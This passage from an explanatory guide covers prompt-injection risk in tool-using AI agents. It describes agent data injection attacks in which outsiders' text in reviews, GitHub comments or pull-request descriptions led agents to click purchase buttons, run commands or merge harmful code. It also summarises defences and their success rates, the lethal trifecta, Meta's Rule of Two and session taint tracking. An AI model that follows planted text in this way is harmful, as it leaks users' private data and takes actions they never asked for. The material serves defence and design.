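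*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes how FIDES and CaMeL reduce this problem by having a separate model process untrusted text. For example, the planning model can have a customer's message saved to a file without reading it, so its context stays trusted. This doesn't help if the next step depends on what the customer wrote, as in AgentDyn's tasks.

### Outsiders' text that a model mistakes for a trusted field

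Giving the model each item's author and telling it whom to trust can fail as a substitute for separate labels, because the model may not keep the author's name apart from the text beside it. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows this with attacks in which an outsider wrote in a field open to outsiders, such as the body of a comment, and the model mistook part of that text for information supplied by the tool.

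They describe the mistake with a short formula, in which $I$ stands for the instructions, $D_T$ for trusted data such as an author's name, $D_U$ for untrusted data such as a comment's body, and $D_A$ for the attacker's text. The symbol $\|$ means that one text is embedded in another.

$$\text{LLM}(I,\ (D_T,\ D_U \,\|\, D_A)) \approx \text{LLM}(I,\ (D_T \,\|\, D_A,\ D_U))$$

The left side shows the real situation, where the attacker's text is inside the untrusted data, and the right side shows that text as part of the trusted data. The attack succeeds when the model behaves almost the same in both cases.

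The agent keeps working on the user's task, so a defence that checks for a change of task or for text that reads like an order may detect nothing wrong. *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing agents, makes a similar point about values such as the account number on a forged bill.

Choi and colleagues demonstrated three attacks on products in use:

| Where the outsider wrote | What the agent then did | Products affected |
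|---|---|---|
| A product review | Clicked "Buy Now" while summarising reviews | Claude in Chrome, Antigravity, Nanobrowser |
| A comment on a GitHub issue | Ran the outsider's command, taking it for a maintainer's fix | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI |
| The description of a pull request | Merged harmful code, as if it had already reviewed it | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI |

The click attack failed against ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, which gives page elements random identifiers that an outsider can't easily predict. The attacks were proofs of concept, and the researchers give no success rates for the products. The Hacker News found no public report of anyone using the method in a real attack. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI confirmed to the researchers that the method works, but Choi told The Hacker News that he had not heard of any fix.

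Asking the user for approval gave little protection. Claude in Chrome asked before clicking but didn't say which element it was about to click. The coding agents showed their reasons for running a command, and those reasons included the false belief that a maintainer had recommended it. A developer would have had to open the GitHub page to find out who wrote the comment.

The researchers measured success rates separately, using six 2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They gave the models tool results and asked simple questions, such as who wrote the first comment. An attack succeeded if the model answered with the attacker's data. This happened in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases with structured data such as emails and GitHub comments, depending on the model, and in 33.3% to 100% with web pages. Newer models may do better or worse.

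They also ran 108 attacks on a test agent that used GPT-5.2, in a version of the AgentDojo benchmark. With no added defence, 49.1% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 0.2% of 935 ordinary injections, which try to pass off text as an instruction. A test limited to ordinary injections would have missed this weakness.

| Added defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when not under attack |
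|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random tags on field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which checks each action against a policy | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL with strict tracking of data | 0.0% | 36.5% |

A filter for suspicious input detected none of the 108 attacks. Another model, which checked whether the agent's actions matched the user's request, flagged 14 but gave the right reason for only one, so anyone relying on the other 13 explanations would have looked for the problem in the wrong place.

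The random tags helped when the attacker had to imitate a particular field, because the attacker couldn't reproduce the tag. They helped less when the agent added up a whole list, such as a history of payments, since the model often counted a false entry even though its tag was wrong.

CaMeL's results show why labels have to follow data through every step. In its normal setting, 23.1% of attacks succeeded. CaMeL attributes these successes to a bug that dropped the "untrusted" label when a second model extracted a value from a tool's result. With strict tracking, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed far fewer of its ordinary tasks.

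Labels therefore need to stay outside the text the model reads, in a record that ordinary code writes and checks. The code should take the author from the field the service returned, before the result enters the model's context. GitHub's filter works this way. If a stranger's comment imitates a maintainer, GitHub's records still list the stranger as the author, so the filter would remove the comment when its minimum is set to "approved".

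If the agent has to read strangers' comments, the filter can't remove them, and the model may still mistake one for a maintainer's. The application can use the separate record when it asks for approval. For example, before running a command that the agent found in an issue, the application could show the developer the name and status of the account that posted each comment the agent had read. That information should come directly from GitHub, not from the model's description of the comments.

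## How to judge a set of tools together

An exposure rating shows whether outsiders' text can reach the model through a tool, but the harm that text can do depends largely on what else the agent can access. If Lena's agent had only `web_search`, a planted instruction could do little more than spoil an answer. If it also had `query_orders` and `send_email`, the same instruction could lead it to email her customers' details to a stranger, although the rating of `web_search` would be the same. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists such chains of individually harmless tools among the threats to MCP systems.

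### The lethal trifecta

The best-known test for a dangerous combination of tools is the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, June 2025) warned against giving one agent all three, which the agents in the GitHub MCP and GitLost cases both had. Removing any one prevents the theft of private data even if the model obeys a planted instruction.

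Willison notes that vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route through which data could leak. A vendor can do this for its own product, but not for a set of tools that a user has assembled from several MCP servers, so the user has to check that set.

Outward channels are the easiest of the three to overlook. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, even one that only loads an image, and any link the agent gives the user to click. Some of these channels don't appear in a list of tools, because the chat window may load the image itself, so a reviewer should also check what the application does when it displays the agent's answers.

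### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers* that the trifecta covers only data theft. Suppose Lena gives an agent `read_issue`, `query_orders` and a new tool, `cancel_order`, but no way to send data out. An issue filed by a stranger could still lead the agent to cancel her customers' orders.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on October 31, covers this case. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, agents "must satisfy no more than two of the following three properties within a session":

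- Property A is that the agent can "process untrustworthy inputs", as it can with `read_issue`.
- Property B is that it has "access to sensitive systems or private data", such as the orders database.
- Property C is that it can "change state or communicate externally". `cancel_order` changes state, and `send_email` communicates.

Meta based the form of the rule on a 2019 guideline for Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser. According to Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, the guideline lets programmers combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

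Meta gives an example of each permitted pair:

| Agent | Properties it keeps | How the operator restricts the third |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | A and B | A person confirms every booking or payment, and the agent opens only web addresses supplied by trusted sources |
| Web research assistant | A and C | The browser runs in a sandbox with no saved logins, and the agent gets little private information beyond the request |
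| Internal coding agent | B and C | A filter admits only text by trusted authors, and people review items it may have blocked wrongly |

The rule allows an agent to have all three properties in one session if a person approves its actions or the operator has another reliable way to validate them. The agent can also start a new session with an empty context, which removes the text from outsiders that it has read.

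An agent may change pairs during a session. In Meta's example, it browses the internet with A and C, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The loss has to be permanent because the web pages are still in the context. Meta mentions only disabling communication, but under its definition of C, the operator would also have to disable any tool that changes state.

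Relying on a person's approval is risky if people approve almost everything. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless, but it suggests that a user who meets a harmful request will have just approved many harmless ones. Meta also warns that a design can follow the rule and still fail because a user confirms a warning without reading it.

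### Can two properties still do harm?

Meta's original diagram marked the combination of A and C as "safe". In an update to his post, which Glama (2025) reproduces, Willison objected that untrusted content and the ability to change state can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without B can therefore change only things that don't matter to its user's security, such as files in a sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk", and one of the rule's authors described the rule as a minimum standard.

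The reply makes the rule consistent, but it leaves the operator to decide which systems are sensitive. Lena might reasonably leave her public issue tracker off the list, since it holds no secrets. An agent with only `read_issue` and `post_comment` would then satisfy the rule, but a stranger could still get it to post insults in the shop's name.

A and B can also do harm together. An agent that reads a forged invoice but can't pay it may still advise Lena to pay. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent this kind of misinformation, but considers it one of the less serious results of prompt injection. An operator who applies the rule should therefore record both that the agent passed and what harm it could still do with its remaining two properties.

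### Lena's twelve tools

Lena's `list_contacts` tool was rated as exposing because her mail program saved strangers' names. Suppose she has since turned that feature off and now types every name herself, which leaves eight exposing tools out of twelve.

| Group | Tools | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Exposing | `web_search`, `fetch_page`, `read_email`, `read_calendar`, `read_issue`, `read_file`, `query_orders`, `get_error_log` | 8 |
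| Private data | `read_email`, `list_contacts`, `read_calendar`, `read_file`, `query_orders`, `get_balance` | 6 |
| Outward channels | `fetch_page`, `send_email`, `post_comment` | 3 |

`fetch_page` is an outward channel because the website's owner receives the address it requests, and the agent may have chosen what that address contains. `web_search` also sends text out, but to the search company, not to an attacker. The table assumes that the error log holds no customer data. If it did, `get_error_log` would belong in the private group too.

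An attack of the kind Willison describes needs one tool from each group, so the number of combinations is

$$8 \times 6 \times 3 = 144$$

One tool can fill two of the three roles. Four of Lena's tools are both exposing and private, and each can be paired with any of the three outward channels, which gives 12 combinations. `fetch_page` is both exposing and outward, and pairing it with each of the six private tools gives 6 more. A reviewer who looks for three separate tools would therefore miss 18 of the 144 combinations, such as `read_email` with `send_email`, because they need only two tools.

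Suppose Lena tries to reduce the danger by making five tools stop exposing the model. She removes `web_search`, `read_issue` and `get_error_log`. She then limits `read_calendar` to the times when she is busy and replaces `query_orders` with `query_order_status`, which returns no free text. Both of these still return private data, so only the exposing group shrinks:

$$3 \times 6 \times 3 = 54$$

Lena's agent has become much less useful, but a stranger can still email it an instruction to send out her files. An attacker needs only one working combination, and the number of combinations reaches zero only when one group has no tools in it. That number is therefore a poor measure of risk, and an agent with 54 combinations isn't necessarily safer than one with 144.

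It makes more sense to choose one group and empty it. Emptying the exposing group would stop the agent from reading email or web pages. Without private data, it couldn't look up a customer's order. The outward group is the smallest, and Lena could empty it by removing `fetch_page` and by sending the agent's email drafts and posting its comments herself. The chat window would also have to stop loading images from addresses the agent writes.

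She could instead divide the tools between two agents:

| Agent | Tools | Exposing | Private | Outward | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | `web_search`, `fetch_page`, `read_issue`, `get_error_log`, `post_comment` | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Office | `read_email`, `list_contacts`, `read_calendar`, `read_file`, `query_orders`, `get_balance` | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Lena would keep `send_email` for herself. The research agent couldn't check an order before it answered a customer's issue, so she would have to do that too. The office agent mustn't pass anything to the research agent, which could publish it.

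### How often public servers supply each part

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) sorts public MCP tools into three similar classes, by whether a tool can bring in outside text (ingestion), read private data (private collection) or send text out (disclosure). Its sample of 1,360 servers, with 12,230 tools, came from two hosting sites and a public list and included only servers packaged to run directly.

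A language model read the tools' descriptions and three people checked its work. This stage flagged 5,666 tools. The researchers then had an agent call the flagged tools, where possible with invented secrets and marked text, and checked the logs to see what each tool did. They verified 1,062 tools, or 8.7% of all the tools.

| Class | Verified tools | Servers with at least one | Share of all servers |
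|---|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | 487 | 128 | 9.4% |
| Private collection | 406 | 155 | 11.4% |
| Disclosure | 190 | 96 | 7.1% |
| At least one class | 1,062 | 370 | 27.2% |

The class counts add up to more than 1,062 because 19 tools belong to more than one class. Two of them belong to all three, including one that runs any command it receives.

The verified figures are probably too low. About 30% of the servers needed accounts that the researchers couldn't easily get, and others needed complicated setups or didn't run reliably. The 4,604 flagged but unverified tools may therefore include many that would work for a user with the right account. The share of tools with at least one of these capabilities probably lies between 8.7% and the 46% that the descriptions suggested.

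The overlap between classes may also be understated. Among the 54 communication and email servers, nine had a verified tool for reading private data, but only three had one for bringing in outside text. Some of the private-data tools may have returned only contacts or settings. But a tool that reads a user's messages normally returns other people's writing, so a reviewer should put it in both classes.

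Only two servers supplied all three classes by themselves, so checking servers one at a time would clear nearly all of them, even though people often connect several to the same agent. Counting only verified tools, ten of these servers picked at random would have about a 21% chance of supplying all three classes together. The chance could be higher in practice because real users choose servers that are useful together.

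Zhao, Hou and colleagues also tested whether such combinations worked. They built ten chains of three popular tools, nine of them by combining tools from different servers at random, and ran each chain ten times in the code editor Cursor. The user asked Cursor for a web page or an email in which instructions had been planted, and Cursor ran every tool call without asking the user. Private data leaked in 36 of the 100 runs, and nine of the ten chains leaked it at least once.

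The remaining chain never worked. It combined a web scraper, a tool that reads work plans, and a tool that creates folders in a music collection. The researchers think these were too unrelated for the model to use together. Some of Lena's 144 combinations may be just as hard to exploit, but an operator can't rely on this, because a different model or attack wording could change the result.

In a further test, a web page tried to make the agent read a private file and email it out. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 53 of 75 attempts, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did in 75 attempts each. This is good evidence that a strong model reduces the risk, but the researchers tested only three wordings of the attack. Willison describes a study in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere repeatedly adjusted their attacks against 12 published defences. They succeeded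 more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. An operator with a strong model therefore still has reason to check the combination of tools.

### Judging what the agent could read or what it has read

An operator can apply these tests to all the installed tools or only to what a particular session has read. Judging the installed tools requires only a list of them, so the operator can do it before the agent runs, but it treats every session as if the agent had used them all. Lena's full set therefore fails the test even on a day when the agent reads only her bank balance.

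McKerchar argues in *Inside the lethal trifecta* that the agents people want nearly always need to read private data, understand outside content and take action. McKerchar writes for Sophos, which sells security products, but the claim matches what happened when Lena tried to remove capabilities. A strict rule about installed tools would forbid many useful agents, and operators may ignore it.

The alternative is to track the session. Model Context Protocol describes how a client could treat a session as tainted once an exposing tool has run, and require more approvals from then on. For Lena, a program outside the model could record whether the model has read outsiders' text and whether it has read private data. Once it has read both, the program requires her approval before any outward call. The order in which the model reads them doesn't matter, because both stay in its context.

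The approval must depend on something that third-party text can't change. *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for grading agents, gives an agent at most 1 out of 3 for marking untrusted text, since a model can still follow marked instructions. To score 2, the agent must either need approval for consequential actions after reading untrusted text or be limited to a list of actions fixed beforehand. To score 3, its design must prevent the text from determining which consequential actions it takes or supplying their details.

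The table compares the two approaches for Lena's full set of tools. A false alarm here means a warning about an action that no hostile text caused.

| What happens | Judging installed tools | Tracking the session |
|---|---|---|
| The agent emails Lena's bank balance to her accountant and reads nothing else | False alarm | No warning |
| The agent answers an honest customer's email with a delivery date | False alarm | False alarm |
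| A hostile email leads the agent to open the orders and write to a stranger | Correct warning | Correct warning |
| A hostile note saved from a web page last month leads the agent to email out her contact list | Correct warning | Missed, unless the note kept its label |
| Lena pastes a hostile web page into the chat, and the agent emails out her bank balance | Correct warning | Missed, unless the program also labels pasted text |

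Tracking saves the most interruptions when an agent does varied work. It saves few for an agent that begins every session by reading email, because one call to `read_email` brings in both private data and outsiders' text. Every outward call after that needs approval, as under the stricter approach. Lena could reduce the interruptions by letting the agent write to a few fixed recipients, such as her accountant, without approval.

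Finer tracking could remove more false alarms. *Silent Egress* (2026) suggests marking text from web addresses as tainted when it arrives and following it into the values of later tool calls. If tainted text had influenced those values, the system could block the call, ask the user or log it. Otherwise the call would proceed. An email to the accountant would go through if its recipient and contents came only from Lena and her bank.

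Influence is hard to detect. A web page might persuade the agent to choose a different recipient without any of its words appearing in the email. Wen (2026) argues in *Ghost in the Agent* that tracking has to cover such decisions, as well as rewording and text that returns through memory. Wen's system looks for all of these, and in a 400-case test it found many more of the flows than FIDES did. But it examines records after a run has ended, so it can help an operator find a leak but not stop one in progress. For live blocking, the two yes-or-no records are cruder but harder to evade, because they don't depend on detecting what influenced the model.

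Parkinson and colleagues propose a method between the two approaches, based on the permissions an agent has held during a session. A property stays with the session even after the agent gives up the permission that introduced it, because the text the agent read is still in the context. Helper agents inherit the properties, and the agent can't clear them by asking for a new session.

Under their scheme, the agent also pays for extra permissions from a limited budget, and the price rises as it approaches a forbidden combination. If a session has $k$ of the three properties in the Rule of Two, the price is multiplied by

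$$\frac{1}{1-k/3}$$

The multiplier is 1.5 with one property and 3 with two. With all three it would be infinite, so the system would refuse the request. The aim is to make the agent prefer tools that need fewer permissions. Parkinson and colleagues propose this but leave open how well it would work. The method would also raise some false alarms that tracking avoids, because an agent may have permission to read email without ever using it.

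Both approaches can miss an attack that passes through several agents. Suppose Lena's office agent saves a summary of complaints, including customers' addresses, in a shared folder. If someone gives the research agent access to that folder, a stranger's issue could lead the research agent to post the addresses in a public comment. A reviewer who had approved each agent's original tools would see nothing wrong, and the research agent's session might show only that it had opened an internal file.

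*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), a paper on coding agents, addresses this by labelling both sessions and shared files for trust and sensitivity. A session that reads a sensitive file becomes sensitive, whichever agent wrote the file. The system then refuses any call that would combine sensitive data with network access or running a program, unless someone authorised has removed the sensitive parts.

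This rule applies even when a session has read no text from outsiders, so it would also stop Lena's agent from emailing her balance to her accountant. It may suit a coding agent, which seldom has a good reason to send secrets over the network. Lena's agents need to send some private data, so she would do better to keep the file labels and require approval only after a session has also read outsiders' text.
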